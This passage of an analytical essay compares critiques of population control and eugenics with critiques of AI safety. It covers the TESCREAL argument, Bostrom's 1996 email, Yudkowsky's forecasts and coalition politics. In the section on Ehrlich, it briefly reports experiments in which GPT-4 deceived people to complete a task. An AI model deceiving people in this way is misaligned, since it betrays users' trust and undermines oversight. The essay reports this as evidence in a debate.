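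The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) called Ehrlich a eugenicist. Dowbiggin lists him among the sterilisation association's past board members, but from the 1960s the association also campaigned against population growth, which was his lifelong concern. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he wanted to improve human heredity. Much better evidence supports the charge that he was willing to use force.

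### Can similar wording show co-optation?

Senderowicz and Nandagiri compared excerpts from the mission statements and strategies of four organisations. One was the International Women's Health Coalition, the feminist group that Joan Dunlop and Adrienne Germain had led, which became part of Fòs Feminista in 2021. The others were the Population Council, the IPPF and Population Services International, a large supplier of contraceptives. Senderowicz and Nandagiri found it hard to tell which organisations cared mainly about women and which about birth rates, because rights and equality were such common themes. They concluded that family planning programmes had adopted feminist language but that feminist values and practices were still largely absent.

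Co-optation would produce similar wording, but population planners would also write about rights and equality if feminists had persuaded them. Organisations that apply to the same donors also have a reason to sound alike. Anyone who treats the similarity as proof of co-optation therefore has to explain how the documents would have differed if the planners had really changed their minds.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Four prominent organisations are a small sample, and not everyone adopted the new vocabulary, since Population Connection warns about overpopulation. The Coalition's origins were also mixed, because its first grant came from a group that lobbied for population control. The borrowing went both ways, as the Coalition's vision includes protecting the "availability of finite resources in the future", which sounds like the language of an environmental group.

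Senderowicz and Nandagiri have better evidence in documents that state a demographic purpose. USAID's website said that one benefit of family planning was that it could reduce the effect of "population dynamics" on natural resources and the stability of states. They consider that phrase a euphemism for concern about high fertility. Even Judith Bruce, whose 1990 framework gave feminists a standard for judging clinics, wrote that better services should help countries meet their demographic goals. She may have believed this or expected it to persuade planners who cared about little else. Her sentence shows that better services and demographic goals were already linked before Cairo, but not which would have taken priority if they had conflicted.

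Their essay also suggests a better test than wording. They replace the usual division between supporters and opponents of family planning with three positions. People who care most about reproductive rights want women to have every method, including natural ones, and accept whatever women choose. People who care most about population prefer long-acting methods and pay for "demand creation", persuading women who do not want contraception to use it. Opponents of abortion and modern contraception favour natural methods. The last two groups disagree about almost everything else, but both want to narrow women's choices.

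An organisation's budget and clinic records can show which position it follows in practice. They might show how much it spends on persuasion, whether it helps women who prefer natural methods, and whether it removes implants on request. The interviews about pressure and refused removals in FP2020 countries are also evidence of practice. They make a good case for co-optation in some programmes, but they do not show that feminist values are largely absent from the whole field.

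### The charge of disguise, from right and left

Anti-abortion groups also say that reproductive health is population control under another name. In *They Now Call Population Control “Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights”*, published on the website LifeNews, Rojas (2026) argues that the United Nations changed its vocabulary because poor countries resented the old one. But most of his evidence concerns abortion. In 2001, for example, a Canadian diplomat acknowledged that his delegation took "reproductive health services" to include abortion, while other governments might not. This is good evidence that governments can agree on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning, but it is not evidence of population control, because a government can legalise abortion without wanting fewer births.

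C-Fam goes further in another part of its series on Connelly's book, claiming that feminist reform made population control more coercive. Its main example is China's sterilisation campaign of 1983, which UNFPA and the IPPF failed to condemn. But that was eleven years before Cairo, and feminists were already campaigning against population control at the time.

Critics on the feminist left use much of the same history to reach opposite conclusions. Senderowicz and Nandagiri want access to abortion, and they want feminists in rich countries to leave the alliance with population planners. They recommend reproductive justice instead, which Black American feminists developed after returning from Cairo. It includes the right to have children as well as to avoid having them, and it treats poverty and racism as limits on both. Senderowicz and Nandagiri complain that people in family planning often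 dismiss such criticism as hostility to contraception. Anti-abortion campaigners use the same quotations, which makes this mistake easy to make, and it can discourage people inside the field from reporting real coercion.

### Pronatalism

Pronatalists, who want to raise birth rates, have gained influence as fertility has fallen, and the Trump administration has adopted some of their ideas. According to Population Connection's *Trump Expands the Global Gag Rule and Contracts the Family Planning Budget*, the administration wants to shift a family planning programme towards promoting childbearing, with less emphasis on modern contraceptives and more on "fertility education". *The Trump Administration Is Overhauling Birth Control Access for the Pronatalist Movement*, an article in The Intercept (Washington, 2026), describes pronatalism as a far-right movement with roots in eugenics.

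Supporters of contraception can therefore now make the same accusation that their opponents make against them. It has some historical basis, since early eugenicists wanted more births among the "fit", but it has most of the same limits as the accusation against family planning. Unlike a payment to every parent, a policy that encourages births in one ethnic group while restricting them in another selects among people, as China's treatment of Xinjiang shows. Senderowicz and Nandagiri note that some pronatalists believe in the "great replacement", a racist conspiracy theory. These pronatalists are open about their concern with heredity or race, so there is no need to trace it back to the 1930s.

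Pronatalism also changes what critics blame the population movement for. Dowbiggin argued in 2006 that groups such as EngenderHealth helped expose the world to depopulation. C-Fam cites Connelly's conclusion that fertility fell just as much in countries without population programmes. These criticisms conflict, because programmes that made no difference to birth rates could not have caused today's shortage of births. The Matlab experiment, where good services lowered fertility, but only modestly, suggests a position between the two.

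Senderowicz and Nandagiri call pronatalism and population control "two sides of the same coin", because both treat women's childbearing as a means to some other goal. If a payment for sterilisation can put unfair pressure on a poor woman, officials should ask whether a payment for a birth can too, although child benefits also help families who would have had the child anyway. Advertising large families is likewise a form of demand creation.

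The comparison is less helpful for choosing allies. A government that discourages contraception could keep feminists and population planners allied, as the Vatican did at Cairo. Population Connection and a feminist clinic can both oppose the American changes without agreeing on whether the world has too many people. Their differences would be clearer if a woman who wanted a fourth child came to them for infertility treatment.

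## The comparison with AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent powerful AI systems from causing catastrophes, for example by pursuing goals that conflict with people's. Much of its early money and talent came from effective altruism, which also appeals to many of the AI donors who may soon fund family planning. Longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism, holds that our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Some critics say these movements have roots in eugenics. Other critics, who want AI to develop quickly, compare warnings about AI to Paul Ehrlich's forecasts of famine.

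### What Gebru and Torres claim

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published a paper called *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or surpass people at almost any mental task. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, the values behind the pursuit of AGI come largely from twentieth-century British and American eugenics. The acronym covers seven movements:

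- Transhumanists want people to use technology to become cleverer, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman".
- Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists, organised in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to overtake people and transform the world.
- Cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, and many of them gathered around the website LessWrong.
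- Effective altruists and longtermists make up the last two movements.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. Early eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by influencing who had children. From the 1990s, second-wave eugenicists hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and argue that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survived in it, along with an "obsession with IQ".

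Their main historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley. Globaia, in its guide to the paper for general readers, notes that he popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Seen & Unseen reports that in 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning its hereditary quality was falling, and called for new techniques of reproduction. C. P. Blacker, who had helped set up the International Planned Parenthood Federation, was the Society's honorary secretary for part of Huxley's presidency. The population movement and transhumanism therefore share at least one parent organisation.

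Two living men connect transhumanism with AI safety. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both were active Extropians in the 1990s. Gebru said at a public event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that she had been surprised by how direct the link was. She gave the example of Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and wanted to create posthuman beings.

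*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says that some critics consider every concern about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that suit people, to be fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Gebru and Torres make the more modest claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on it do not hold them.

### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He used a racial slur to show how most listeners would hear such a statement. He was writing about how to communicate, and thought such bluntness might be a poor strategy with outsiders.

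Torres came across the email in 2022 and asked others on the list whether it was genuine. Bostrom heard of this and published *Apology for an Old Email* on 9 January 2023. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening of embryos, including for some enhancements. According to a passage he quotes, Oxford University investigated and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

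In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres objects that Bostrom rejected his old email without denying its central claim about race and intelligence. The objection is fair, but an old email is weak evidence about a whole field, and Torres puts more weight on what Bostrom published later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, the threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, lists "dysgenic pressures" along with nuclear war and hostile AI. He wrote that if less intellectually talented people kept having more children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Frederick Osborn had expressed nearly the same worry about industrialised countries in 1960. Bostrom added, however, that measured IQ had in fact been rising.

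The email also resembles Osborn's advice to pursue eugenic goals under another name, since both men separated what they believed from what outsiders would accept. But Osborn influenced a large research budget when he adopted that approach, whereas Bostrom was a student arguing on a mailing list.

### People, money and ideas

Historians have documented all three kinds of link between eugenics and population control. For AI safety, Bostrom and Yudkowsky clearly brought in transhumanist ideas, but the link through people from eugenics to transhumanism is weak. It rests heavily on Huxley, who died in 1975, thirteen years before the Extropy Institute opened. Osborn, by contrast, was a leading eugenicist when he became vice-president of the Population Council.

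The money that Gebru and Torres trace comes from technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that study existential risk, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, points to a cryptocurrency tycoon's $665 million gift to one of them, the Future of Life Institute. Gebru has also said that effective altruists put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. None of this money went to a eugenics society, so the payments are not comparable to the Population Council's grants to the American Eugenics Society. They better support the complaint that the same circle finances both the companies building AI and the groups warning about it.

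The strongest link is in the ideas. A former effective altruist reported that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring people that subtracted points for an IQ below 120 and added points for work on subjects such as AI. When asked in 2012 how he would design a eugenics programme, Yudkowsky suggested a tax or benefit based on what each child was expected to cost or contribute to society. The question was hypothetical, but his answer closely resembles the incentives and disincentives of population policy.

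These examples concern inherited attitudes, which matter more if they shape what an organisation does, as the commitment to "qualitative" research did at the Population Council. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), comes closest to testing whether this happens in AI safety. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva and Oduro attribute the omission to the safety movement's intellectual roots.

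The sorting rules produced part of this result. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper about a medical system that treats Black patients worse would therefore normally have counted as ethics. The figures show that researchers keep the two subjects apart, but not why.

AI companies' safety rules are better evidence, because they affect what the companies do. Most require safeguards once a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape human control. According to Silva, most set no such threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. A company might have left discrimination out because of a view about whose suffering matters, or because other staff and existing laws already dealt with it. Only records of how the company wrote its rules could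 show which reason applied.

### Replies to the charge

Transhumanists deny that their movement is eugenics. In its published answers to common questions, most of which Bostrom wrote, the World Transhumanist Association condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects their assumptions about race and class. But in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, Lakshmanan (2018) describes Bostrom and two other scholars as "new" eugenicists, who want individuals rather than governments to decide how to use biotechnology. Torres expects that even this "liberal" version would restrict freedom in practice.

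Osborn's career supports the critics on one point. He too wanted eugenics to work through voluntary choice, so a proposal can renounce force and still be eugenic. His programme was eugenic because it aimed to improve a population's heredity. A philosopher who recommends embryo screening to raise average intelligence has that aim, but a couple who screen an embryo for a disease do not. Some transhumanist proposals are therefore eugenic and others are not. Testing whether an AI model deceives its users is not eugenic, because it has nothing to do with anyone's heredity.

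Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects to treating the seven movements as one ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan concedes that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both believe AI will largely determine the future. Shared assumptions like this one are a good reason to study the bundle's history, but not to conclude that a person who holds one of its beliefs holds them all.

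The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whom Torres criticised in 2023, argues that the history matters less than whether the danger is real. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the case in three steps:

- People can build a machine that far surpasses them in the abilities it would need to take over the world.
- They could do so fairly soon.
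- Unless they take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare.

None of these steps depends on human heredity. A critic could object that the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, an idea that IQ testers and eugenicists spread. Häggström's wording largely avoids this problem because it refers only to the abilities needed to take power. The steps may still be wrong, but testing them requires evidence about machines.

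Häggström calls Gebru and Torres's method "grievance archaeology" and accuses them of unfairly cutting the second part of a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton said he considered superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those problems already exist and "need to be confronted urgently". Silva and Oduro also leave out the second part. Hinton does rank the dangers as the critics say, but his full statement removes the suggestion that he did not care about discrimination.

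Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. They write that engineers can test a product designed for a particular job, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. They add that calling the pursuit of AGI "safety" lets companies make unsafe products and avoid blame for them. Betsy Hartmann made a similar charge of co-optation against population agencies. A company's budget and conduct would be better evidence for or against this charge than the history of its ideas.

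Many people who worry about AI also have no personal tie to these circles. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) describes John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read a magazine article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He now runs an organisation that warns the public about AI. His case shows that someone can take up the argument without the transhumanism, even though he learned it from Yudkowsky, who is a transhumanist.

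### AI warnings and Ehrlich's famines

The comparison with Ehrlich concerns failed prophecy rather than eugenics. In spring 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. Within days, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) called him a false prophet like Ehrlich. The essay argues that both men expected catastrophe, impressed educated people and recommended drastic measures. It also asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he had been wrong.

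In 2023 the essay casually denied that a superintelligent system was "anywhere close to being built", a claim that is much harder to defend now. According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), an AI system proved that conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, in November 2026, and human experts have since checked the proof. By then AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems are not yet superintelligent. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

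The essay also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison of fighting a superintelligent AI to playing chess against a computer, because a chess program can practise millions of games under fixed rules. Mathematics and programming share some of this advantage, since a computer can often check the answer. AI's success in these fields shows that its superiority is not confined to board games, although it does not prove that AI would win a political or military struggle.

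Yudkowsky's record gives the comparison some force. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, recalls that in 1996 Yudkowsky expected computers to overtake humanity in 2021, a date he soon changed to 2025, and that he also predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These failures are a reason to distrust his dates, but they are weaker evidence against the danger itself, which Hinton and others have independently judged serious.

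Yudkowsky's central forecast is also harder to test than Ehrlich's. Ehrlich extended a measured trend and named the decade of the disaster, so by 1980 anyone could see that he was wrong. Yudkowsky's forecast is about what happens if someone builds such a machine, so the years before then cannot refute it. This also protects it from the simplest form of the Ehrlich objection. Some evidence can come earlier, though. Häggström cites experiments in which GPT-4, a model released in 2023, deceived people to complete a task. More such behaviour in stronger models would support the warning, and reliable honesty in them would weaken it.

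### Emergencies and the use of force

In 2023 Scott Alexander, a rationalist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed Ehrlich and eugenics in a dialogue between three fictional characters. Adraste wants to keep eugenics taboo, because even voluntary proposals have led to force before. Beroe answers that the same rule would make environmentalism taboo too, since far more people were sterilised out of fear of overpopulation than for eugenics. Coria argues that Ehrlich was mistaken but not wicked, because he sincerely expected a catastrophe and put his case to governments, which agreed with him.

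Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but admits he finds it hard to say where she goes wrong. He agrees with Beroe that past atrocities should rarely stop people from discussing an idea, because a society that bans discussion cannot correct its mistakes. He makes no claim about AI in the dialogue, so applying the dialogue to AI safety is an inference.

The Indian Emergency suggests that a government's approval is not the safeguard Coria takes it to be, since India's government had silenced its critics and the men of Uttawar could neither refuse nor appeal. For AI, the equivalent test would be whether the people affected by an emergency measure could challenge it, and whether anyone could end it if the forecast proved wrong.

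Longtermism could make emergency measures easier to justify. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people. If an action lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰, a change far too small to measure, its expected value would be:

10⁵⁸ ÷ 10⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

That is more than 100 million times the number of people alive today, so a person who took the sum literally could excuse almost any present harm. Torres considers this the most dangerous feature of longtermism. Brennan replies that philosophers mostly treat such sums as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who worry about AI generally think the danger is large and near. Häggström now prefers to tell the public that everyone alive is at risk. This avoids the astronomical numbers, but Ehrlich's warning also seemed urgent because it described a threat to people then alive.

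AI safety has run no coercive programme, which is the most important difference between the cases. The closest parallel to Ehrlich's proposals is Yudkowsky's call for governments to track the sale of advanced chips and, if necessary, destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. No government has adopted it. Brennan points out that states already weigh the risk of nuclear war against other dangers, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on advanced AI, which someone would have to enforce.

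Individuals can still turn to violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

India's quotas most affected labourers and villagers who needed something from an official, while limits on AI would mainly restrict large companies that can hire lawyers. Pessimists Archive argues that a pause would lead to the deaths of patients waiting for drugs that AI could help to discover. That would be a serious harm if AI did lead to those drugs, but a pause would not require officials to force a medical procedure on anyone.

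### A broader coalition

By 2026 some supporters of AI safety were asking for allies outside their own circles. Transformer reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. It argues that the movement should join people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, data centres and children's safety. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that such a coalition might stop campaigning about extinction, which ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll. Population planners took a similar chance at Cairo, and Malcolm Potts believes that the subject of population growth was dropped as a result.

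Transformer takes its model from the climate movement and does not mention Cairo, so the comparison with Cairo is also an inference, but Transformer's interviews offer some material for it. Sherman says that his main concern is extinction and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". People who lose their jobs to AI could ask whether Sherman's allies would still help them if doing so did nothing to prevent extinction. Bella Abzug had a similar worry in 1994 about governments that promised to educate girls.

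Häggström and Alexander have both urged AI ethicists and safety researchers to join forces. Häggström cites two studies suggesting that the two fields need not compete. In one, AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, when warnings about extinction from AI were in the news. In the other, people who had read about extinction risks became more willing to support action on present harms. These findings are preliminary, but they make an alliance look possible.

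An appeal for unity falls short of the bargain made at Cairo, where the planners gave up quotas and accepted a list of new health services in return for feminist support. AI safety organisations have made their critics no comparable offer. They could, for example, give the critics a say over research money or press companies to include discrimination among the harms their safety thresholds cover.

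Yudkowsky and Torres both want to halt the development of advanced AI. But Torres expects safety advocates to resume the race once they believe they can control the technology, and regards superintelligence as a harmful project even then. Torres and Yudkowsky could support the same pause without agreeing on what should end it, just as feminists and population planners left their deepest disagreement for later.
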